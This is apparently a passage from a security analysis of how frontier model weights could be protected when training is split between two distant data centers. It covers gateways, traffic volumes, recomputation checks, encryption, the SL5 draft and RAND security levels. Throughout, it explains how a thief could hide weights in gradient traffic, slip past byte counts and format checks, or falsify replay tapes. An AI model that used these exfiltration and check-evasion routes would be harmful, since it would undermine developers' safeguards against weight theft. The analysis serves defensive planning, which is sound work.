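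The components are fast enough to handle this traffic. Programmable chips called FPGAs can read and timestamp network traffic at 800 Gbit/s or more, according to nacicankaya, and automated stock trading networks already use them. FPGAs can also compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, at that speed. Two FPGAs could handle the example's average rate of 1.6 Tbit/s. If the gradients left in bursts of 9.6 Tbit/s, the operator would need 12 FPGAs or enough memory to smooth the bursts.

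Packet loss complicates this design. The sender has to transmit lost packets again, and to the gateway each retransmission looks like a second message for the same position. The gateway could solve this by keeping a copy of all data the other site has not yet confirmed and resending it itself when needed. With the 21-millisecond round trip of NVIDIA's test, that copy would take up about 4.2 GB at the link's average rate of 1.6 Tbit/s. In Meta's system, the receiver also sends a short message before each transfer to signal that it is ready and specify where the data should go. A gateway would have to let these messages through or produce them itself.

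Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's method for training on groups of chips that do not wait for one another, would need more exceptions. The sizes of its 24 fragments are fixed, so a gateway could keep a list of them. But the groups that contribute to each update vary with timing, network delays and failures, as *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* explains. The gateway would also have to let through the full set of weights that a newly joined group fetches, and every exception gives an intruder more opportunity to send data out.

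The larger weakness is that format checks cannot distinguish a gradient from the model's weights. In the example, both consist of a trillion 16-bit numbers. A strict gateway would still make theft harder, because an intruder would have to replace part of the gradient rather than add data to the stream. Replacing much of it would disrupt the training run, which the developers might notice. No developer has publicly described using such a gateway between training sites.

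### What traffic volume reveals

In July 2026, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit AI safety organization, published measurements of training traffic in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026). Sarbakysh and Moskvin wanted to know whether a bandwidth limit could help show outsiders that a data center was running finished models and not training new ones. They rented two machines, each with two NVIDIA A100 GPUs, and connected them by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link.

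The training tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. For comparison, the inference tests, which ran finished models, used Llama 2 70B to produce text and two other models to generate images and short videos.

| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | about 1 GB/s in one comparison, 2 to 3 GB/s in others |
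| Text inference | about 10 kB/s on average |
| Image generation | peaks of about 700 kB/s |
| DiLoCo, one exchange every 500 steps | almost none between exchanges, with spikes of 150 to 200 MB/s |

In the first comparison, training produced about 100,000 times as much traffic as text inference. DiLoCo reduced the total for a training run from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, a factor of 100. Exchanging updates only once every 500 steps should have reduced the traffic several hundredfold, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin do not explain the difference.

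The paper also estimates the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model with 671 billion parameters. Its gradient is 1.3 TB, so ordinary training with 10-second steps needs more than 100 GB/s. A group of 72 GPUs running the finished model would send out about 1.4 MB of text per second, even if each GPU produced 10,000 tokens per second. The ratio of training traffic to text output is again around 100,000 to 1.

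The measurements come from a very small system with four older GPUs, and the model used for text inference fitted on one machine. Companies often spread a model over dozens of GPUs in many machines, which creates more internal traffic. The monitor took a reading every 15 seconds, while an exchange of gradients lasted only milliseconds, so the figures are averages and the peaks were much higher. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they are fairly confident in their conclusions but less so in the details.

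The large difference in volume helps protect weights mainly at the ordinary gateway, where a copy of the model would be obvious, as would stray synchronization traffic. In the experiment, loading a model onto the machines caused a spike far above the normal level of inference traffic. On the training link, a transfer of the same size would be hard to see among the gradients. The running example's link carries 3 TB in the 15 seconds between two readings, more than a full copy of the model. Google already uses instruments that take readings in less than a millisecond, but it would still be difficult to tell one kind of data from another.

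Suppose the operator could account for 99% of the bytes on the link. The unexplained 1% of 1.6 Tbit/s is 16 Gbit/s, or 2 GB per second:

2 TB ÷ 2 GB per second = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

A copy reduced to 4 bits per weight would take about four minutes, or longer over the same share of a slower link. To match the protection of the ordinary cap on this link, the operator could leave only one byte in three million unexplained, or about 640 kB per step. With 4 kB packets, the operator would have to account for all but about 160 of the 500 million packets in each step.

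A gateway can count bytes exactly, so one with a fixed schedule might meet this standard for data that an intruder adds to the stream, but counting cannot reveal data that replaces part of a gradient.

### Checking the contents by repeating the calculation

A gradient closely resembles noise because it is a long list of small positive and negative numbers that changes at every step, with no words or file names for a filter to search for. A filter could detect a plain copy of the weights by comparing the traffic with the model, but detecting a copy disguised as a gradient would require knowing what the real gradient should have been.

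Encryption is another obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that decrypt data only inside the chip and encrypt it again before the rest of the server can read it. This would protect the weights from an intruder who controlled the server, but it would also hide the gradients from a gateway. The operator would then need the chips to report hashes of the unencrypted data, or would have to give the gateway the keys, which would create another place to steal the model from.

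The remaining option is to calculate some gradients a second time. In the running example, it could work as follows:

1. The gateway computes a hash of each block of gradient data that it forwards and records it in a log. Changing even one bit of the block would give a completely different hash.
2. The site keeps everything needed to repeat the step: the weights, the optimizer state, the batch of text, the software and its random seeds.
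3. A checker selects steps at random, without telling the site in advance, and repeats them on separate machines.
4. The checker computes hashes of the new results and compares them with the log.

nacicankaya proposes a similar arrangement for inspections between parties that do not trust each other. The inspector's devices record hashes of the traffic, and the operator keeps the contents in case the inspector asks for them later. The devices should hash only the contents, because operators rarely keep the address information attached to each packet. Storing that information as well would roughly triple the inspector's storage needs.

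The log can be small. If the gateway recorded one 32-byte hash for each gigabyte, the log would grow by 64 kB per step, or about 550 MB a day, which is a tenth of the example's outbound cap. But the checker also needs the model, so it has to be inside a weight enclave. In ordinary data parallelism, site B could run the check because it has the same weights and optimizer state as A. It would need only A's share of the text, which is about 20 MB for 5 million tokens. An intruder who controlled both sites could defeat this check, so an independent machine would be safer.

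The main technical difficulty is that repeating a calculation on AI chips does not always give exactly the same result. Computers round their results, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds the result back to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds another 4. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. AI chips add thousands of values, often in an order that depends on which calculation finishes first. Two runs can therefore differ in their last digits, and so have different hashes, even when both were done honestly.

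Developers can force the chips to add in a fixed order, which may slow training. Otherwise, the checker has to compare the numbers themselves and accept small differences, so the site must store the full 2 TB for each step that might be checked. If the checker ignored the last binary digit of each 16-bit value, a sixteenth of the data, about 6%, would go unverified, and 1% was enough for an intruder to copy the model out in 17 minutes.

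Repeating a step takes as much computation as the original, so checking 1% of the steps adds about 1% to the run's total computation. The checker also needs the weights from just before the step. If the site saved a checkpoint only once an hour, reaching a randomly chosen step would require repeating about 180 earlier ones on average. The site could avoid this by saving extra checkpoints when the checker asked for them, or by using B's copy.

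A small sample might miss a theft. If an intruder replaced 1% of the data in each of 100 steps, checking a random 1% of all steps would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of catching at least one altered step. Checking 5% would raise this to over 99%. Replacing more data in fewer steps would lower the chance that an altered step is checked, but would do more damage to each affected gradient. A check might also finish after the weights had been stolen, so sampling is better at detecting theft than preventing it.

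Decoupled DiLoCo can replay a training run, which could help. Timing differs from run to run, so the central synchronizer records an "event tape" of which messages each group of chips had received at each step, how much text the group had processed, and when it failed or recovered. During a replay, the software follows the tape instead of reacting to current conditions. The same groups contribute to each update with the same influence, and each group applies the update at the same step. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* claims that the replayed run matches the original bit for bit.

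The system can also save a consistent checkpoint that includes messages still in transit, without pausing training. A checker could replay a short stretch of the run from such a checkpoint. Replaying 24 steps would cover a full cycle of fragments.

Google developed the tapes to study failures and compare training methods, so using them for security would require changes. The tape reproduces only the order of events, so for a replay to match the original run, the arithmetic inside each group of chips must also be repeatable. An intruder who controlled the synchronizer could falsify the tape, so the checker would need an independent record from the gateway. A replay is also less resilient than the original run because the same groups have to take part as before. If one fails, the replay normally has to restart from a checkpoint.

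Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention two prototypes of physical network taps, devices that copy traffic for inspection, by the groups Ulyssean and Amodo. nacicankaya recommends starting with data centers that only run finished models. According to the same study, inspectors would begin with random samples of the traffic inside a data center, and the optical taps would cost roughly 0.2 to 1.5% as much as the whole facility. A link between two sites has far fewer fibers than the network inside either one, so it might be an easier place to test the method on training. Such a test would have to record gradients at full speed, repeat a sample of the training steps on other machines and show that honest runs produce matching hashes.

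## How much does a second site weaken a boundary built around one facility?

A second site gives a thief another building to break into and a fast link to tap. If the operator protects both buildings equally well, the second roughly doubles the chance that someone gets into at least one. The link could matter more, because it can't have a low cap on outbound data, so encryption has to protect the weights on that route. The SL5 standard treats it as an open question whether encryption can do this against the most capable states.

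### What a second site adds

In ordinary data parallelism, site B holds the same weights as site A, so an intruder at B could copy the model from B's own servers and would gain nothing more from the gradients A sends. The added risk comes from weaknesses at B, on the link between the sites, and in the systems they share.

Site B may be easier to break into than A. RAND (2024), in the report that introduced the five security levels, notes that a thief can still steal a well-protected organization's weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A new site also brings its own guards, technicians and suppliers, and strengthening security at A does not protect B from them.

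Encrypting the link does not protect the weights if the second building is poorly secured, because the computers there have to decrypt the weights to work with them. According to elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the weights sit in working memory during training, where several layers of software can reach them.

The sites also share software, a schedule and usually some administrators. An intruder who steals an administrator's credentials at B may gain control of A without going there. The encryptors at the two ends share keys, so a thief can try to steal the keys from whichever end is less protected. The link carries data into A as well, which gives an intruder at B a way to attack A's machines or sabotage the model with false gradients.

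Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the task force behind the SL5 draft, argues in her talk *Security* that every increase in complexity gives attackers more to exploit. She wants developers to simplify their systems radically, but splitting a training run between two sites joined by a long link adds complexity.

### Replacing a slow line with encryption

At a single capped site, an intruder who has defeated every other defense still needs a year to send out the model in the running example. The fast link offers a quicker route only if the thief can read it, since site B has the same cap on its own exit. Reading it takes two steps:

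1. Tap the fiber between the buildings. A cable 1,000 km long passes many places with no guards.
2. Decrypt the traffic, for example by exploiting a flaw in the encryptor or by bribing someone who can get the keys.

If an intruder at site A sent the weights in place of a gradient, the thief would have all 2 TB in 10 seconds. Without that help, the thief would usually also need an earlier checkpoint, unless the sites exchange the weights themselves.

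Good encryption may be as hard to defeat as a slow physical line, but unlike the line, it no longer slows the theft once a thief has the key. This matters because RAND recommends that high-security developers maintain independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It calls for two layers at its third security level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. On the training link, the operator loses the layer that the cap provides and has to replace it.

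Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that encrypt data before it leaves the chip. Such chips could provide a second layer of encryption, because someone who had broken the encryptors at the edge of the building would still see only ciphertext. But the drafters write that current commercial chips fall short. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory, and the makers of commercial chips do not claim to protect them from physical attacks.

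### The SL5 draft's single-facility rule

The SL5 draft takes the strictest published position. It requires each weight enclave to fit inside one facility and allows no direct network connection to enclaves elsewhere. Transfers too large for the cap go on encrypted drives.

The draft is less strict about the wider SL5 network, where researchers work without direct access to the weights. That network can include several data centers and remote offices, for example in San Francisco, if every location meets the physical security requirements.

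| | Weight enclaves | Wider SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| Location | one facility each | several data centers and offices |
| Network connection between facilities | no direct connection between enclaves | allowed, with two encryptors in series |
| Large transfers between facilities | encrypted drives | encrypted links |

All traffic between facilities must pass through two inline encryptors in series at each end, so that it is encrypted twice. The two encryptors must come from different manufacturers, a principle the US National Security Agency (NSA) calls the "Rule of Two". A flaw in one company's hardware, software or key handling would leave the other layer intact. Both devices must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Level 3 is the second-highest of four levels and includes protection against physical tampering.

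Thiergart and colleagues do not directly explain why an encrypted link is acceptable for research data but not for weights. One likely reason is that research secrets can be much smaller than weights. Thiergart noted in her talk that an important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which would pass through any useful cap almost instantly. The operator therefore has to protect such secrets in other ways. Weights are large enough for a cap to protect them, but a fast link would remove that protection.

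The draft also requires cables that carry enclave traffic out of the guarded area to run in a protected distribution system, which is cabling built to make physical access difficult or easy to detect. In ordinary government facilities for classified work, this rule applies only to unencrypted traffic, but the draft extends it to encrypted traffic. An operator could build such cabling between neighboring buildings, but building and monitoring it over 1,000 km would be far harder.

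The drafters are not certain that the single-facility rule is necessary. One of their main open questions is whether long-distance connections "can be adequately secured against nation-state adversaries", even with several approved encryptors in series. They invite security analysis that might justify a network connection. If these connections cannot be adequately secured, the drafters expect the physical-media requirement to severely limit or rule out distributed training.

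They are also unsure whether FIPS 140-3 Level 3 is strong enough. The NSA certifies a stricter class of encryptors, called Type 1, which is available to the government and its contractors. A private developer might need the government's cooperation to use them.

### What RAND recommends

RAND based its five levels on interviews with 32 experts, including government specialists and senior staff at AI companies. For each level, RAND describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop and lists the measures it would probably need. The table gives the measures that matter most for a second site.

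| Level | Attackers | Where the weights may be and how much data may leave |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | mainly in ordinary cloud data centers |
| SL2 | professional hackers making opportunistic attacks | only on servers, with checks for unauthorized copies |
| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders | in a few centrally managed locations |
| SL4 | state hackers in standard operations | in isolated setups, each with a hardware limit on output |
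| SL5 | the most capable states in top-priority operations | in a completely isolated network, with at most 50 GB leaving per month |

None of these levels limits a developer to a single copy. At SL3, the developer can have separate copies for training, research and customers. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, must approve setting up a copy in a new data center. At most 20 people should be able to make copies.

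At SL4, each copy must sit in a protected setup, which may range from a single device to a whole data center. The hardware limit covers all continuous connections between that setup and the outside world, including the company's own offices. RAND suggests a limit of 5% of the size of the weights per year, but says the right figure needs more research. In the running example, that would be 100 GB a year, a twentieth of the example's cap. Synchronization traffic averaging 1.6 Tbit/s would use up the year's allowance in half a second.

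SL4 therefore permits a second site with its own copy, but a continuous training link between the two would break the limit. The operator could try to avoid this by calling both data centers one protected setup. The boundary would then have to include the cable between them, and none of RAND's examples extends beyond a single data center.

SL5 is stricter still. RAND expects training to run on a completely isolated network, and its limit of 50 GB a month includes data that leaves on drives. The training link would carry that much in a quarter of a second. RAND also proposes tamperproof devices that would hold the weights and never release them. It lists two unsolved problems with this, whether the devices should synchronize weights between chips during training and how to stop a thief from extracting the weights through gradients.

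The experts disagreed about these upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about output limits, which some considered extremely useful and cheap and others considered ineffective and very disruptive. RAND's recommendations summarize these opinions, and nobody has shown that a facility built to the recommendations would stop a state attacker.

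Later guidance deals mostly with individual facilities. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 facilities that would run finished models behind one-way data diodes. The design doesn't cover training. In 2024, RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable, but it now believes developers could build these facilities with proven technology. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency services and pilot projects because they would have limited connectivity and fixed software.

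*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, describes a general layout for AI data centers. Chips exchange gradients inside a computing zone, while a separate access zone connects the facility to outside networks. Guo and Tomlinson suggest that some high-security data centers could limit the speed of the gateways in the access zone. This works if gradients stay inside the building, but with a second site, chips would also have to exchange gradients over a line outside it.

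### The case for treating both sites as one network

An operator could reply that it owns both sites, encrypts the link and can run them as one internal network. Meta and Google already build networks that join data centers this way. An attacker would have to break the encryption or get into one of the buildings, and a large company may be able to guard two buildings about as well as one.

Most developers also have more urgent weaknesses. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, and she said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops. That estimate is now more than a year old. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also describes current best practice as falling short of SL5. For a company with weights on laptops, a second guarded data center would add little to the overall risk.

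A second training site can weaken the boundary even if the weights will end up at several sites anyway because developers need many data centers to serve customers. A site that only runs the finished model doesn't need a fast outbound link to the others. It can receive the weights once and then send out only answers, which an operator can filter, compress and limit. Greenblatt's figures imply that OpenAI outputs 600 GB of text in a whole day, which the running example's training link could carry in three seconds.

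Some valuable models may never reach that many sites. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to earn more from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. It could keep those models in one facility, in which case training across two sites would be the only reason for a second copy to exist.

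Encryption can also make training slower and more expensive, as AWS warns in *Protect Communications Between ML Compute Instances in a Distributed Training Job*. AWS offers encryption as an option for customers who train a model on several of its cloud machines, which usually send one another information about the model, such as weights. The warning is about traffic within a cloud service, so the effect on a dedicated link between two sites could be quite different.

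### How many encryptors the link would need

Encryptors would have to keep up with the training traffic. A fast link can split its data among many of them running side by side. The table shows how many the running example would need at three assumed device speeds. The totals cover both ends of the link and the two layers that the SL5 draft requires on its wider network, but no spares.

| Speed of one encryptor | Traffic spread evenly (1.6 Tbit/s) | Traffic in bursts (9.6 Tbit/s) |
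|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 64 | 384 |
| 400 Gbit/s | 16 | 96 |
| 800 Gbit/s | 8 | 48 |

If each encryption device handles 100 Gbit/s, carrying 1.6 Tbit/s takes 16 devices per layer at each end, or 64 for two layers at two ends. A data center with thousands of AI chips can manage that many, but each device needs keys, updates and inspections, and gives an attacker another place to look for flaws. Fast encryption built into an ordinary network switch would not meet the draft's rule unless it had the required certification.

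An encryptor can also break, and a secure one should then fail closed, blocking traffic rather than letting it through unencrypted. One broken device would therefore slow or stop the exchange, and the chips at both sites might have to wait. Thiergart and colleagues list the design of backup systems for such encryptors as another open question.

### How the risks add up

Suppose that each site has a 2% chance per year of a successful break-in, and that the sites are independent, so a break-in at one makes a break-in at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that at least one of n sites suffers a break-in is

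1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Sites | Chance of at least one break-in per year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 4.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% |
| 23, as in Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 37% |

The 2% is invented, and the real figure depends heavily on the attacker. The experts RAND consulted gave the most capable states more than an 80% chance of getting inside help from an arbitrary target through bribery or similar means. If the risk at each site were 80%, a second site would raise the total to 96%. A developer facing such an attacker should expect break-ins even at a single site and would depend much more on the cap.

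The sites are also unlikely to be independent, because they use much of the same hardware and software, and a single flaw could expose all of them. RAND notes that finding a flaw in widely used software is expensive, but using it against another target may cost very little. In the 2017 WannaCry attack, one piece of malicious software infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries.

The simple formula overstates the chance of at least one break-in when sites share weaknesses. Suppose half of each site's 2% risk came from a flaw common to all of them. The chance of at least one break-in across four sites would then be about 4.9% instead of 7.8%, because the same flaw would often lead to break-ins at several sites. If all of the risk were shared, the chance would be 2%, the same as for one site.

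In other respects the formula understates the risk. It treats each site's risk as fixed, but connecting the sites can raise the risk at both, since an intruder can move from one to the other. Attackers also choose their targets. If site B had a 10% yearly risk and site A had 2%, the combined risk would be 11.8%, nearly all of it from B.

The cap matters most after a break-in, when it can keep an intruder from stealing the weights. Suppose only one in ten intruders at a capped site could stay unnoticed long enough to send out the weights. Two capped sites without a link would then have a total theft risk of about 0.4% a year. If the operator added a link that a thief had a 1% chance of reading each year, the total would rise to about 1.4%, mostly because of the link. If that chance were 0.01%, the total would hardly change.

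These percentages are also invented, but they show that the disagreement depends on how much one trusts the encryption. Someone who trusts two layers of it can treat the second building as the main added risk and reduce that risk with guards and careful vetting. But anyone who thinks a state could probably get the keys should worry more about the link, even if both buildings are very secure.

### A single guarded campus

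Several buildings on one guarded campus are a middle case, because the operator can treat them as one site and cap only the traffic that leaves it. Meta's runs across neighboring buildings could in principle work this way, but a run between Microsoft's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta could not.

A short cable is also much easier to protect. For SL5, RAND recommends checking all equipment in the isolated network frequently, for example every week, for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables. A security team could inspect a few kilometers of cable on the operator's own land that often, but could hardly do the same for a route across several states.

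The SL5 draft seems to leave some room for this arrangement. Its rule on protected cabling mentions encrypted connections between buildings, which suggests the drafters expected some enclave traffic to cross a campus. But they have not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A developer would need to know whether several buildings behind one fence count as a single facility.

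A campus still has more doors, staff and equipment than a single building, and an insider with access to all the buildings could attack any of them. The buildings may also share power, cooling and fire protection. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet decided how much to separate these systems between guarded areas.

Sites a short drive apart, such as Google's around Council Bluffs and Omaha, lose most of the advantages of a campus because the cables between them usually cross land that the operator does not control. The operator would still have much less cable to watch than it would between sites 1,000 km apart.

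## Do low-communication methods help or hurt the protection of the weights?

Low-communication methods make the weights safer if the developer would otherwise connect the same sites with a full-speed link, because a slow link is easier to encrypt and check, but they make the weights less safe if they lead the developer to keep copies at more sites or at poorly protected ones. Either way, the synchronization traffic in the running example would far exceed the outbound cap.

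### How far the traffic exceeds the cap

With DiLoCo synchronizing every 500 steps, the two sites would exchange updates about 17 times a day. Each would send 34.6 TB a day, the size of 17 copies of the model, while the cap allows one copy a year. Shortening each value to 4 bits would cut the volume to 8.6 TB a day, still about 1,600 times the cap.

The table also includes SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes. The last column shows how long it would take to send a 2 TB copy of the weights at each link's average rate.

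| Method and setting | Sent by each site per day | Multiple of the cap | Time to carry one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | 17 PB | 3.2 million | 10 seconds |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 16 bits | 34.6 TB | 6,300 | 83 minutes |
| DiLoCo, H = 500, 4 bits | 8.6 TB | 1,600 | 5.6 hours |
| SparseLoCo, H = 30 | 7.9 TB | 1,400 | 6 hours |
| SparseLoCo, H = 500 (hypothetical) | 0.47 TB | 86 | 4 days |
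| Outbound cap | 5.5 GB | 1 | 1 year |

The SparseLoCo row with H = 500 combines settings from different experiments. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports tests of SparseLoCo only at intervals of 15 to 100 steps.

The cap lets 16 bits per weight leave each year, or 0.044 bits per weight per day. One exchange takes 0.22 bits per weight in the version of SparseLoCo that Lidin and colleagues used for Covenant-72B. Each exchange would use up five days of the cap, so the sites could synchronize only once every 43,000 steps, with nothing left for logs or test results.

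Better encoding would help a little. SparseLoCo uses 12 bits for the position of each value it sends, although Lidin and colleagues calculate that about 7.4 would be enough in theory. They kept the simpler encoding because the more efficient one slowed the exchange too much. Sites that synchronized every few days could tolerate the delay, but they would still have to wait 3.3 days between exchanges.

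Sending far fewer values would bring the traffic under the cap. If each site sent only 0.05% of the values, an exchange would be about 0.85 GB, and the sites could synchronize about every 1,350 steps. That interval seems plausible by itself, since DiLoCo's developers tested intervals of up to 2,000 steps on a small model. But *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* found that sending so few values made the model worse. If a future method avoided this loss of quality, the developer would no longer have to rely on encrypting the link, because the cap would limit a thief to one copy a year whatever the link carried.

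### Why a slower link is easier to protect

A slower link needs fewer encryptors. If each encryptor handles 100 Gbit/s, ordinary data parallelism needs 64 in the example. DiLoCo with H = 500 can run over a 64 Gbit/s link, which needs four, one for each of the two layers of encryption at each end. The developer could also choose from slower certified encryptors, especially with Streaming DiLoCo, which spreads the traffic out.

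Simulations of a model closer in size to the example also show a drop in the bandwidth required. Charles and colleagues estimated that keeping the chips computing 95% of the time while training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would require 687 Gbit/s with data parallelism and 28 Gbit/s with DiLoCo at H = 300.

The operator can also open the link on a fixed schedule. In the example, an exchange takes about four minutes over a 64 Gbit/s link, and a gateway could disconnect the fiber during the 83 minutes of training between exchanges. Without such a schedule, much of the benefit would disappear, because an intruder could send a full copy of the weights over the idle link in about four minutes.

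Each site could keep a complete record of what it sent. Over a 90-day run, a site's outgoing updates would take up about 3.1 PB, compared with 1,600 PB for ordinary gradients. Investigators who became suspicious of a site in the third month could then examine everything it had sent since the first day.

Low-communication training also gives them more time to catch a thief. If the operator cannot account for 1% of a 3.2 Gbit/s stream, an intruder could use that 1% to send 32 Mbit/s, or 4 MB per second:

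2 TB ÷ 4 MB per second = 500,000 seconds, or almost six days.

At the full speed of data parallelism, the same 1% would send a copy of the weights in 17 minutes. A copy compressed to 4 bits per weight would take about a day and a half over the slower link.

Suppose an intruder hides the weights in the synchronization traffic by replacing 1% of each update, and a checker repeats the training behind a random 5% of the exchanges. On average, the checker would reach an altered update after about 20 exchanges, a little over one day into a theft that takes almost six days. If the data centers exchanged ordinary gradients instead, the intruder would usually finish the theft before the first check was complete.

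However, each check is harder because the checker has to repeat 500 training steps instead of one, and small rounding differences can grow from step to step. The chips would probably have to do their arithmetic in a fixed order for the repeated steps to match honest work. Site A would also have to save its optimizer state for the checker, because in DiLoCo each site has its own and doesn't share it.

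Lidin and colleagues use a test that needs less computation to detect participants who contribute nothing useful. A validator runs small batches of text through the model before and after applying a participant's update and measures whether the loss falls. It also checks whether the loss falls more on the text assigned to that participant than on other text. A gateway could use the same test to reject a block of weights disguised as an update, since adding it to the model would almost certainly raise the loss. But if an intruder replaced only 1% of an update with weights, the rest might still improve the model enough to pass.

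### More sites, and weaker ones

The same reduction in traffic lets developers train at sites that a full-speed link could not reach. Google trained its 12-billion-parameter test model over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which Douillard says is achievable with existing internet connections between data centers. He presents this as a way to use spare computing power "wherever it sits", including older chips. A developer who follows this advice would choose sites for their spare chips, and those sites may have weaker guards, locks or vetting.

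Older chips are a particular problem for a developer aiming at SL5. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the encryption features they want in AI chips take years to develop and that developers can't add them to existing chips.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* shows how the number of copies of a model could grow. In one test, the researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model on four permanent groups of chips and added up to 12 more at times, imitating capacity that becomes free at night. In the run that added the most groups, training took 38% less time for the same total computation. Each group needs a full copy of the model, so if every group were at a different site, the model would be in up to 16 places, some of them only temporarily.

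The loss of model quality limits this growth somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training computation. If the trend held up to 10,000 copies, training would need about six times as much computation for the same result. A developer with a few large sites therefore has little reason to add many small ones, unless the chips there are very cheap.

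Some methods let small sites take part in training without holding a full copy of the model. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) combines SparseLoCo with splitting the model by layers and compressing the activations. With links of 100 Mbit/s to 1 Gbit/s between the parts, the chips could stay busy more than 97% of the time. The main experiments used a model with only 512 million parameters, and the heaviest compression noticeably reduced quality.

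### The synchronizer and the ordinary gateway

Decoupled DiLoCo's central synchronizer is one more machine that holds the whole model. It runs on CPUs and has to read the weights to average them, so the weights would have to be unencrypted there, outside the protected AI chips that Thiergart and colleagues want. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, the groups of training chips also copy their updated weights into their servers' ordinary memory after each step. The operator could encrypt those copies, but would have to secure the synchronizer by other means.

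Low-communication traffic can also be hard to tell from ordinary egress by volume. With SparseLoCo and H = 500, each site would send 470 GB a day, less than the 600 GB of text that OpenAI's customers would receive each day by the figure Greenblatt cites. An operator might be tempted to send the updates through the same gateway as the answers and raise the gateway's limit, instead of building a separate link. At 600 GB a day, an intruder could take the model in just over three days. An alarm for unusually large transfers would also be less likely to detect training traffic on the wrong line.

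### Smaller updates for thieves

In reinforcement learning, compression can help a thief who already has an older version of the model. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of the weights, when stored in 16 bits, did not change from one step to the next. The training software keeps a more precise copy of each weight, but most updates are so small that they disappear when it rounds the copy to 16 bits.

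One method sends only the weights that have changed and their new values. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduces an update from 14 GB to 140 MB, and the receiver still ends up with an exact copy of the full weights. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar reductions, by factors of 60 to 101, for models with 8 to 671 billion parameters.

An update reduced a hundredfold would be 20 GB in the running example. Sending it to a second site under the cap would take less than four days instead of a year. But the cap would also protect the new version less, because a thief who already had the previous version would need to steal only the 20 GB update.

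The same weakness can affect a single-site run. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier work in which an entire reinforcement learning stage changed only 5 to 30% of a model's weights. A thief who already had the model from before that stage would need only the changed weights. In the example, their values would amount to 100 to 600 GB, not counting their positions, and would take between 18 days and three and a half months to send under the cap. A limit of one copy a year therefore protects the final model much better if earlier versions are equally well protected.

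### Carrying the updates on drives

Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites whose weight enclaves cannot share a network link under the SL5 draft could run reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day on encrypted drives.

If each site sent the combined result of a day's training, every drive in the running example would carry a 2 TB outer gradient. The sites would train for 8,640 steps between exchanges, and a 90-day run would have 90 exchanges. Exchanging an ordinary gradient once a day would not work, because the run would have only 90 training steps.

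The daily volume would still be 365 times what the cap allows. The couriers would take about 60 TB a month out of each site, which would also exceed RAND's SL5 limit of 50 GB a month, since that limit covers drives too. Using couriers replaces a limit on speed with control over who handles the drives and the keys.

An interval of 8,640 steps is more than four times the longest that DiLoCo's developers tried on their small model, and 29 times the longest that Charles and colleagues tried. Larger models may tolerate long intervals better, but Charles and colleagues also found that the best outer learning rate rose with the interval. So a developer would have to find new settings for the daily exchange, and testing them over even ten exchanges would take ten days.

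Larger batches could reduce the number of steps. According to Charles and colleagues, DiLoCo handles them better than data parallelism does. If each site used batches four times as large on the same chips, each step would take about four times as long, and a day would contain 2,160 steps, which is close to the longest tested interval. But larger batches often need higher learning rates, which could make the two models drift apart faster.

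Delay is a more basic problem. Suppose it takes 12 hours to carry a storage drive between sites 1,000 km apart. If both sites trained for 12 hours and then waited for the drives, they would together do no more work than a single site that never stopped. They could keep training while the drives were in transit, but each would receive an update 4,320 steps old. The Streaming DiLoCo paper tested delays of no more than 10 steps.

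Carrying the updates on storage drives works better over short distances. Writing or reading 2 TB takes about half an hour at 1 GB per second, so sites an hour apart by car could finish an exchange in two hours. Waiting for one exchange a day would take up about 8% of the training time. Bandwidth hardly matters here, since a car can carry uncompressed updates as easily as compressed ones.

### Custody and lost drives

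A 90-day run would involve 180 deliveries, 90 in each direction. If each delivery had a 1 in 10,000 chance of theft, the chance of at least one theft would be about 1.8%. Strong encryption would make a stolen drive useless without its key.

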